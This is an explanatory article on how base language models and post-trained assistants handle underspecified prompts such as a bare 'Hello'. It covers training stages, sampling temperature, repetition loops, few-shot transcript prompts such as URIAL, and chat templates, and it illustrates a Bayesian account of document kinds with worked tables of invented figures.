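# How base language models and post-trained assistants respond to underspecified prompts

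## Base models, assistants and underspecified prompts

A language model is a program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given text. Developers train one in two phases. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on post-trained models, and few of their users ever encounter a base model.

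A prompt, the text a person enters, is underspecified when it leaves out something a good response depends on. Someone who types only "Hello", for example, doesn't state who they are, what they want or even that a conversation has begun. The difference between base models and assistants is clearest with prompts like this. A base model continues the prompt with text that could plausibly come next in a document, whoever its writer might be, while an assistant replies to the person who wrote the prompt and has to fill in much of what the prompt omits.

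The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), an online explainer for teaching staff, compares how the Base and Instruct versions of Ministral 3 8B, released by Mistral AI in December 2025, respond to the prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The Base model continued the text as if the two sentences were the start of a document. Across the explainer's prompts, it tended to produce more questions of the same sort, sometimes in loops. The Instruct model addressed the person, acknowledged the feeling and gave a clearly structured response.

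The base model responded the same way to a plainer request. Given "List three causes of World War I.", it produced what looks like a page from a homework-help site, with two user names, their ID numbers and timestamps five minutes apart in November 2013. The passage the university printed lists no causes of the war, but a homework-help site is a reasonable guess about where such a sentence might appear on the web.

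This pair may not represent others well. According to the University of New Mexico's *How these artifacts were made* (2026), the faculty member behind the explainer first tried a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but its outputs were so coherent that they looked nearly like an assistant's. Ministral gave a sharper contrast. The faculty member also rejected a suggestion to compare Ministral's base model with Qwen's assistant, because any difference might then have come from the model family instead of the training stage. Even the matched pair differs in one way besides training. The Instruct model received its prompt inside a chat template (fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking), while the base model received only the prompt text.

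### Tokens, prediction and sampling

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Ministral 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *Ministral 3*).

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Pre-training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, by lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Liu and colleagues used a variant in which they shrank a larger model, Mistral Small 3.1, and trained the smaller one to match the probabilities that the larger one gives to each possible next token. Neither objective rewards the model for satisfying a reader.

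A model can still learn to answer questions from pre-training alone. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives the example of a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". Text in that form usually continues with the answer, so a base model is likely to write "Paris". It is less likely to follow a request for a data record with one exact field and no other text, because pre-training didn't specifically penalise it for ignoring such constraints. The training data also included tutorials, forum arguments and unfinished lists of questions, and the model may continue the prompt in any of those forms.

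To produce text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

If one token is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely at temperature 0.1, the setting in the New Mexico comparison. At temperature 2, it is only about 1.4 times as likely. Low temperature therefore helps explain the base model's loops, because once a pattern of repeated questions becomes the most likely continuation, the model almost never samples anything else. High temperature does not always add variety. When the University of New Mexico project asked another model, Qwen3 14B, settled factual questions,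 the answers barely changed even at temperature 2, because nearly all the probability was already on one answer. An underspecified prompt may have many plausible continuations, in which case temperature affects the output more.

### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses to requests, written by people or a stronger model. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, but the training text now consists of questions followed by answers that come to an end. Raschka describes the result as a change in response policy, with SFT making knowledge that came mostly from pre-training easier to draw out with an ordinary request.

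Preference tuning makes the responses that people prefer more probable. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For Ministral 3 Instruct, Liu and colleagues used a related method, online direct preference optimisation. The model wrote two responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7, a reward model estimated how likely each was to be preferred, and training weighted the two accordingly. A response that fell into an endless loop automatically lost, so training directly penalised one of the faults seen in the base model. Preference tuning may explain the Instruct model's empathy, direct address and hedging, as the University of New Mexico explainer says, but comparing the first and last models in the pipeline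 cannot separate its effects from those of SFT.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for working through problems to a good result. Mistral's Reasoning models are trained from the base model rather than from Instruct. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on worked chains of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, code and visual problems. A further round covered general chat. Another language model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The reasoning models still lagged in ordinary conversation, so the team added preference tuning at the end. This significantly improved the 14B and 8B models on public chat benchmarks, but not the 3B model.

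### What a prompt can leave out

Some prompts contain no task. They are an extreme case of underspecification, consisting only of a greeting such as "Hi", a single word or nothing. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, and gave "Greetings and Chitchat" its own category. Conversations in that category averaged 1.05 turns, compared with 3.13 for tutoring. Because every conversation has at least one turn, no more than about one in twenty can have continued past the assistant's first response.

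Other prompts set a task but omit a detail needed to settle the answer. "What is the best team in the league?" does not specify the league or the sport. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) divides such gaps in factual questions into finer types. A component may be missing, as in "what's the capital?" with no country. A name may refer to more than one thing, as "the Giants" can mean a football team or a baseball team. The perspective may be unclear, as when a question about a war breaking out could be meant in the political or the military sense. Or the question may lack a standard, as when someone asks for the "best" smartwatch. The question in the paper's title comes from a widely used benchmark and has several of these faults, since it does not specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the year. The benchmark's official answer is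 Manchester City. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which was scored as wrong, though a different reading of "championship" could explain it.

To find out how much such gaps lower scores, Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite the underspecified questions while keeping the official answers fixed. GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions, the benchmark that contains the football question, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting models could see the official answers, so the gain is an upper bound. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that mostly include enough information already, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse after the rewrite.

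*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested how missing details affect research agents, which search for sources and write reports. In a large proportion of cases, leaving just one key detail out of a query made the report cover less of what the user needed. Leaving out the user's preferences usually did less harm, and often no statistically significant harm.

An open task includes all the information it strictly needs but still allows many good answers. "Write a poem" is a complete instruction, but one person may want a limerick for a colleague's retirement and another an elegy, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. Researchers disagree about whether to call this underspecification. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) places open-ended requests on a scale of underspecification, whereas *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and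 Zafar, 2026) classes "Write a poem about AI" as correctly specified with infinitely many valid answers. The broader usage suits the study of what models fill in, because a model writing a poem must choose a form, a tone and a length even if nobody asked for them. But it blurs a practical difference. A model that guesses the wrong league has failed the person who asked, while a model that writes a sonnet may have done nothing wrong, and its habits become visible only when many people make the same request.

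### How common underspecified prompts are

Estimates of how often prompts are underspecified run from about 2% to more than 75%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five datasets for evaluating language models, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. GPT-4o could give each query several labels. In a separate step, three models judged whether each query needed more context before anyone could respond to it. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, and Huang and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over 3,824 questions from four factual benchmarks.

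| Source | What counted | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | Open-ended: allows several detailed responses | 76.17% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Subjective: the answer rests on opinion or values | 18.69% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Incomplete: essential information is missing | 18.27% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Ambiguous: has more than one interpretation | 1.87% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Needs more context, in the judgement of all three models | 52.5% (1,881 queries) |
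| Kirsten and colleagues | Lacks the detail required for a concrete answer | More than 75% |
| Huang and colleagues | Has no unique interpretation without further context | 15.9% to 53.4%, depending on the benchmark |

The two figures near 76% measure different things. Malaviya and colleagues count "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as open-ended, since the best explanation depends on how much the reader already knows. Kirsten and colleagues defined a well-specified query for GPT-4o as one that can be given a concrete answer without guessing the user's intent, and the antibiotics question could well meet that definition. Their high figure is probably due in part to the sample. They kept only English questions of 15 to 100 characters that ended in a question mark, which removes the long prompts in which people paste a document or explain their situation, as well as short ones like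 "hi" and "write a poem".

The classifier behind the third set of figures made many mistakes, agreeing with existing labels on 71% of one test set and with an expert's labels on 77% of another, smaller one. Some of its decisions also stretch the definition of "underspecified". One question in FRAMES, the benchmark with the highest rate, depends on which disease killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier marked it as underspecified because historical accounts disagree about the cause of death, even though the question's meaning is clear.

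Malaviya and colleagues labelled 18% of benchmark queries incomplete. This is the closest figure to a rate for prompts that omit a necessary detail, but it doesn't describe everyday use. None of these studies gives a rate for prompts with no task. In the Australian logs, Ma and colleagues counted greetings as self-expression, a group that made up 16.7% of conversations. Greetings alone must account for less, because the group also includes role play, games and talk about relationships.

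## What a base model does with a bare greeting

A base model treats "Hello" as the beginning of a document rather than as a message to an assistant. The document could be a letter, the transcript of a cooking video, a scene in a novel or a request for help on a programming forum, so the continuation depends heavily on which kind of document the model takes it to be.

### Inferring the kind of document

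Let *x* be the prompt, *y* a possible continuation and *z* the kind of document. Then

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ_*z* *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*) *p*(*z*|*x*).

The probability of a continuation is a weighted average of its probability in each kind of document, where the weight is the probability that the prompt comes from that kind. The weight depends on how common that kind is in the training data and how often it opens with this prompt. If code files were twenty times as common as letters, but letters were a hundred times as likely to start with "Hello", a document starting with "Hello" would be five times as likely to be a letter as a code file.

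The formula holds for any collection of documents that someone has sorted into kinds. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) further claimed that language models behave as if they were applying it. They used this claim to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, a model can predict the later sentences of a training document only by inferring what sort of document it is, and it applies the same skill to a prompt. The lines about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie resemble short biographies, which tend to give a nationality after a name.

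Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial documents, each produced by a random process with its own hidden "concept". As the number of examples in the prompt grows, an ideal predictor settles on the right concept, provided that for every rival concept

Σⱼ KLⱼ > ε_start + ε_delim,

where the sum runs over the tokens of one example. KLⱼ measures how far the right concept and the rival differ in what they predict for token *j*, and the two ε terms allow for the unnatural joins between examples. Evidence about the concept therefore accumulates token by token. The theorem is about prompts made of examples, but the same reasoning suggests why a greeting is so hard to place, since it contributes only a token or two.

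The proof assumes the model matches its training distribution exactly, and the experiments used a small synthetic dataset. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) starts from the same equation but cautions that a model may not compute a weighted average and may switch abruptly from one concept to another. It is safer to use the formula to describe a model's output than its internal calculation.

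Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of prompt length in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained small models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars and had them complete sentences from openings of different lengths. The ordinary model's sentences were grammatical 0% of the time from one token, 81% from five and 83% from fifty. The team also trained a model with labels identifying the grammar on half of its sentences, much as other researchers have put web addresses in front of training documents. Without a label, this model still scored zero from five tokens and needed ten to reach 74%. The zeros partly reflect the models' weakness at starting sentences, not just ambiguity about the grammar, because a perfect model could have chosen any grammar that fitted the opening and followed it to the end.

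### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works for a base model that receives only "Hello". A "reply" is any continuation that answers the greeting.

| Kind of document | Probability after "Hello" | Chance of a reply in this kind | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or video transcript | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Letter | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Fiction | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
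| Forum post | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Code tutorial | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Chat log | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.106 |

The model replies to the greeting about 11% of the time. As many of those replies occur in fiction as in chat logs. In fiction, another character replies and the story continues. The total is sensitive to the share of chat logs. Moving 0.05 of probability from blogs to chat logs would raise the total to 15%.

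The uncertainty over kinds is −Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) log₂ *p*(*z*|*x*), or about 2.4 bits. Six equally likely kinds would give 2.6 bits, so the uncertainty is close to the maximum for this list.

That uncertainty shrinks as the model writes, because every token it samples becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If the first few tokens are "everyone, and welcome back", a video transcript is by far the most likely kind of document, and a letter is almost impossible. The formula therefore predicts that the model will keep to one kind of document within a run but that the kind will vary between runs, so it might write a video transcript one time and a letter the next.

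### Fluent text that isn't a reply

In *Before and After Alignment*, a developer writing as Shimo4228 typed the Japanese word for "hello" into the base version of Mistral 7B. The output repeated the greeting, switched to English, welcomed everyone back to "another anime review" and began discussing a series called *Yuru Camp*. The Instruct version returned the greeting and asked how the user was. The base model's review is the expected kind of output, a coherent document of a type that often opens with a greeting. But a single output doesn't show how often the model would have answered the greeting instead. The file size, only 4.1 gigabytes for about seven billion parameters, also implies that the model was a compressed copy.

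When a base model receives no greeting at all, only its training mix determines the kind of document it writes. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), a blog post, reports the most likely text from several models given only the token that marks the start of a document. Mistral's base model began a guide to the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Llama 2 and a version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote programming questions. Llama 3 8B wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic problem and answered it correctly. Google's Gemma produced an endless string of start tokens, which the post attributes to a faulty download or an accident in training.

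Apart from Gemma's, these outputs are fluent, and none of them addresses a reader who has just said something. But they are a poor guide to what the models usually write, because they come from the post's search for each model's single most likely text, which favours formulaic documents. An arithmetic problem can follow a template almost word for word, while a travel article could begin in thousands of ways, each with a small share of the probability. A templated text can therefore be the most likely one even if such texts make up little of the training data.

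Larger samples exist for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares text that the base models wrote from an empty prompt with text they wrote after 1,000 tokens of a human document. For each output, the team searched the training data for passages with a similar meaning, then divided the similarity score by the typical score for human writing from outside the training data. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as new human text is.

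The unprompted text was closer to the training data than the prompted text, in both model families and at both sizes, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The gap was largest for short passages. This fits the idea that a base model with no context falls back on its training mix. But part of the gap may come from the choice of prompts. The human documents came from Reddit and research papers, in a collection the models hadn't trained on, so the prompts may have steered the models towards subjects their training data covered less well.

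Davydov and colleagues also read 50 unprompted outputs from each SmolLM2 base model and removed the ones that seemed incoherent, 8 from the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 7 from the smaller one. So about 85% of the texts from these very small models made sense to a reader.

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on larger models through a method for working out what a model trained on. The researchers gave base models prompts chosen not to steer them towards any kind of text, then ran the output through a classifier that sorts text by source. The classifier makes predictable mistakes, such as confusing similar sources, so they measured these on text of known origin and corrected for them. The table compares the training mix with the estimated mix of the output, in per cent, for the largest model they tested and for OLMo 3, the newest.

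| Source | LLaMA-1 65B, training | LLaMA-1 65B, output | OLMo 3, training | OLMo 3, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| Code | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 | 3.6 | under 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Books | 4.5 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Research papers | 2.5 | under 0.1 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.5 | under 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

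Luo and colleagues score the match by adding up the differences between the two mixes, halving the sum and subtracting it from 100%. LLaMA-1 65B scores 94% and OLMo 3 scores 86%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing that everything is web text would score 82% for LLaMA-1 and 77% for OLMo 3. The match is good for web pages but unreliable for the rarer sources. Stack Exchange, the only listed source where people routinely answer each other, is almost absent from the output, though the classifier may have labeled some of it as web pages.

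The wording of the prompt had a large effect on some models. OLMo 1B scored 94% with neutral prompts but 23% with prompts in the style of an explanatory text, and coding prompts had the same effect. LLaMA-1 65B still scored 91% with explanatory prompts but dropped to 55% with coding prompts. The term *p*(*z*|*x*) in the formula represents this effect, since changing the style of the prompt changes the mix of documents the model writes.

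Together, these results make it likely that a large base model given a sparse prompt usually writes some ordinary kind of document. None of these studies measured how often a large, recent base model replies to "Hello", which would require sampling that greeting many times and counting the replies.

### Loops and other degenerate text

Base models can also fail by repeating a word, a sentence or a pattern until they reach the output limit, which researchers call degenerate text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) ran post-trained models without a chat template. They counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the output. The anime review would not count as degenerate under this definition, because it fails as a reply but is fine as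 text.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models shrunk by deleting some of their parameters, separates the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Small changes in the chance of staying have large effects. A model that stays in a loop with probability 0.99 at each step has a 37% chance of still being there after 100 steps, compared with 0.6% if the probability is 0.95.

The decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token, affect both. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this leads to loops because a likely phrase, once produced, becomes part of the context and makes its own repetition more likely. Low temperature, which caused the Ministral base model's loops, has nearly the same effect. Suppose the repeating token in a loop has a probability of 90% and a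 single alternative has 10%. At temperature 1, the model leaves the loop after ten tokens on average. At temperature 0.1, the odds against leaving at each step are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

A small error in the model can be enough to start a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) includes an artificial search task in which a model learned from a "teacher's" worked solutions. At temperature 1, the model's solutions were about as long as the teacher's (29.6 steps against 29.9). With greedy decoding or a low temperature, the model kept returning to the same one or two paths. It had learned the teacher's probabilities nearly correctly, but these settings made it choose a slightly preferred option again and again.

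Sampling at full temperature doesn't remove the problem entirely. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which reviews the research on degeneration, describes a feedback effect in which each repetition raises the probability of the next, so a loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. It also cites research that attributes loops to repetition in the training data and mechanisms inside the network. Base models' output is also somewhat less varied than their training data, even before decoding methods narrow it further. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three families of base models openings of three to five tokens and compared the next few tokens with what followed in the training documents. By their measure, the continuations in OLMo's training data had the variety of about 339 distinct outputs, compared with 297 for OLMo's own continuations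 with full sampling and 219 with greedy decoding. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, too short to contain much of a loop, but they show the narrowing a few words into a document, which is where a model would be after a greeting.

Smaller base models tend to repeat themselves more than larger ones. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave base models prompts that called for more facts than exist, such as one introducing a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. With greedy decoding, smaller Pythia models tended to fill the remaining places by repeating earlier answers, while larger ones invented new answers. More training also reduced repetition. Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated itself after its first few billion tokens of training, then shifted towards correct and invented answers. Random sampling reduced the repetition but produced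 more false answers.

A small model might loop less after a greeting than after an impossible list, because "Hello" has thousands of good continuations, while a model that has run out of Olympic colours has none left. The SmolLM2 outputs also suggest this, since the 360-million-parameter model was about as coherent from an empty prompt as the one nearly five times its size. Large models can also loop. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop in Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, inside a commercial coding tool.

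An informal pilot posted online reported much worse results for Llama 3 8B Base. Over about 20 runs per condition, the model produced no structured text from an empty prompt or a single word, and tended to repeat the word. But the design made loops likely, because the software fed the model's output back in as its next prompt. The model was also a heavily compressed copy, and text from the command-line program had leaked into the first set of baseline runs.

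The pilot's scoring could also miss structured text. It searched the output for patterns such as "I am an assistant", headings, bullet points and statements of a plan, so a well-written letter could match none of them and count as unstructured. The same model wrote and solved an arithmetic problem when given only the start token, so the set-up probably explains much of its apparent lack of structure in the pilot.

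### Is the output poor?

People who use a base model by accident often think it's broken. In the forum post *AI model (llama) is producing garbage output*, a user entered "Hello, what is your name?" and got back more questions, including where the reader lived and how old some unnamed people were when their parents died. This output is consistent with a base model continuing the prompt as a questionnaire, though a faulty installation could produce something similar.

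By the standard the model was trained on, such a continuation may be very good. Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, and in the worked example a reply follows "Hello" in only 10.6% of documents. Consider just the question of whether a reply comes next. A model that predicts a reply with probability *p* has an average loss of

−0.106 log₂ *p* − 0.894 log₂(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest, at 0.49 bits, when the model predicts a reply with probability *p* = 0.106. A model that expected a reply 90% of the time, as an assistant would, has a loss of 2.99 bits, about six times as much. Pre-training on those documents would make it less likely to answer greetings.

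Degenerate text may also be partly accurate prediction, though the case for this is weaker. Some real documents, such as song lyrics, log files and spam, repeat lines, and one that has repeated a line ten times may well repeat it again. A model that gives the eleventh repetition a high probability could be right, given the preceding text. The mistake, if there is one, came earlier, when the model or the decoding rule produced the first few repetitions. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, causes much of the problem in such cases. Pre-training teaches a model how likely each token is, but this does not imply that a string of the most likely tokens will look like a typical document.

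A low average loss doesn't guarantee good predictions after a greeting, either. The average covers every position in every training document, and very few of those positions are one or two tokens from the start. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiment, models trained with and without labels had practically the same average loss on unlabelled text. But when given five-token openings, the model trained without labels wrote grammatical sentences 81% of the time, while the one trained with full labels never did.

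A base model can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful to a user who types "Hello", because most training documents that begin with that word are not messages to a chatbot. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the user is addressing one, though even a speaker label before the greeting would be a partial clue.

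## How a two-party transcript turns continuation into reply

Speaker labels identify the kind of document far better than a greeting alone does. If the prompt reads "User: Hello", with "Assistant:" on the next line, a base model still only continues the text. But the text now looks like a chat log that stops where the assistant's message would begin, so the most plausible continuation is a reply.

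### The greeting with labels added

Carrying the invented figures for "Hello" one step further shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of all chat logs starting with "Hello" use these labels, compared with 2% of code tutorials, 1% of fiction and forum posts, and 0.1% of everything else. Writing *l* for the labels, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each kind of document:

*p*(*z*|*x*,*l*) = *p*(*l*|*z*,*x*) *p*(*z*|*x*) / Σ_*k* *p*(*l*|*k*,*x*) *p*(*k*|*x*).

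Each kind's new probability is its old probability times the chance that it would contain the labels, divided by the sum of these products across all kinds so that the results add up to 1. For chat logs, this is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, divided by 0.03055, or about 0.82.

| Kind of document | Probability after "Hello" | Chance of the labels | Product | Probability with labels | Chance of a reply | Contribution to replies |
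|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or video transcript | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.00030 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Letter | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Fiction | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00150 | 0.049 | 0.30 | 0.0147 |
| Forum post | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00150 | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| Code tutorial | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00200 | 0.065 | 0.02 | 0.0013 |
| Chat log | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02500 | 0.818 | 0.90 | 0.7365 |
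| Total | 1.00 | | 0.03055 | 1.000 | | 0.754 |

The probability that the text is a chat log rises from 5%, the lowest of any kind of text, to about 82%, and the probability of a reply rises from about 11% to about 75%. Uncertainty about the kind of text falls from 2.4 bits to 1.0.

The 75% is probably too low, because the table assumes that the labels don't change the chance of a reply within each kind of document. A code tutorial that has just printed a greeting and the label "Assistant:" will very likely print a sample answer next. If a reply followed 90% of the time in every kind of document, the total would be 90%. So the labels make a chat log more likely, and they also indicate whose turn it is in any kind of document.

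### What the format assumes

The two labels imply several things that "Hello" alone does not. There are exactly two speakers, and each reply ends before the other speaker's turn begins. One user message leads to one assistant message, whereas people in real chats often send three in a row. The labels also imply that one speaker asks and the other serves. This comes entirely from the names, since "Alice:" and "Bob:" would give the same alternation, but Bob might not be helpful.

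A base model satisfies the last assumption awkwardly. In training documents, a reply is usually followed by the label "User:" and another message, and the model has learned to predict those along with the assistant's lines. Unless the software stops it, it goes on to write both sides of the conversation.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) gave Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model, the start of a transcript between a human and a bot described as very intelligent and helpful, in which the human asked for a synonym for "bright". The model continued the transcript with a passable answer about brightness and illumination, then wrote a new line in which the user asked for the same synonym, and answered again. When Thomas supplied a different second question, about an antonym of "complicated", the model answered it and then made up a third, about the difference between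 reality and fiction.

Older models reproduced the transcript format without meaningful content. The smallest GPT-2 produced alternating labels with nothing after them, and the largest filled both sides with question marks. Yet the largest GPT-2 has more than twice as many parameters as the Qwen model. Thomas guesses that training data made the difference, since Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and GPT-2 on perhaps 10 billion. The test used only one prompt, with greedy decoding, which itself encourages repetition. Thomas also corrects an earlier claim that base models could do this, because it rested on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had already had some instruction training.

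### From fourteen conversations to three examples

People who used GPT-3 in 2020 had to work around its tendency to follow a question with more questions. According to O'Reilly, they put a couple of answered questions before their own, marked "Q:" and "A:", and left the last "A:" blank for the model to complete. This worked but was brittle, because a single space after the last "A:" changed the tokens the model received and could make it write one word over and over.

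In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used the method to build a general assistant. They gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. After finishing a reply, the model began the person's next turn by writing the label "Human:", and the software cut it off there.

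The team excluded unprompted models from its comparisons because they would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop string. A prompt with one conversation seemed to do worse than the full set. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code and the two largest models better. The models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though the conversations contained no refusals of dangerous requests. In terms of the document formula, the examples identified a type of character, and the models had learned from pre-training how such a character usually behaves.

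A prompt this long takes up space and computing time on every request. Simply training on its text wouldn't do the same thing. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will almost certainly write 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it has no reason to start a new text with 64. They therefore proposed context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match the predictions of the original model with it. If *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text and *p*₀ is the original model, training minimises

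*L*(θ) = KL(*p*₀(*X*|*C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*)).

The loss is zero when the new model predicts every text as though the fourteen conversations came before it. This is a particularly direct example of training that supplies what a prompt leaves out. The training worked nearly as well as the prompt itself, which human raters preferred about 53% of the time.

Later researchers made the prompts shorter or better targeted. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) searched 9,716 example requests for those most similar to the new one and placed the closest match right before the question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) went back to a fixed prompt, called URIAL, which contains a general description of the assistant and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total. The sample answers imitate the style of commercial chatbots. They respond to the question in a friendly way,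 go through numbered points and end with a short summary.

OpenAI models scored answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With a plain question-and-answer template, Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90. URIAL raised this to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Llama 2's official chat version. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 of its official Instruct version.

That result did not hold up well on other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. The table shows some of their results.

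| Model | Base with URIAL, turn 1 | Base with URIAL, turn 2 | Post-trained, turn 1 | Post-trained, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first turn only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn it always lost, usually by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because each of URIAL's examples contains a single exchange. Such a transcript suggests that each question stands alone. When they extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but its Instruct version scored 7.73.

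Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings, greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. Base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with those settings and no examples, and 7.00 with URIAL.

### Inside a chat template

Today's assistants get the transcript from a chat template. The template marks turns with special tokens reserved for that purpose, instead of words like "Human:", which can turn up in any text. This table shows the shortest template for the message "Hello" in the format OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

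| Position | Token | Token number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | 200006 | A message begins |
| 2 | "user" | Ordinary word | The speaker |
| 3 | Content marker | 200008 | The message text comes next |
| 4 | "Hello" | Ordinary word | What the person typed |
| 5 | End marker | 200007 | The message is over |
| 6 | Start marker | 200006 | Another message begins |
| 7 | "assistant" | Ordinary word | The next speaker |

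Only one of the seven tokens comes from the user. The model continues after the seventh, first writing a channel marker and the name of a channel, which shows whether the text that follows is private reasoning or meant for the user. It then writes another content marker and the text itself. At the end of its final answer, the model produces a return marker (token 200002), and the software stops generating. In normal use, a system message also precedes the greeting.

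Askell and colleagues used "Human:" to mark where a reply ends, and end-of-turn tokens serve the same purpose. *Key Concepts*, Alibaba's guide to its Qwen models, distinguishes them from end-of-document tokens. During pre-training, an end-of-document token separates one text from the next, which is usually unrelated. An end-of-turn token means that one speaker has finished and the conversation may go on. Most software recognises only one kind of ending, so Qwen's developers set it to the end of a turn for the chat models. The guide describes Qwen's base models as not knowing the chat template.

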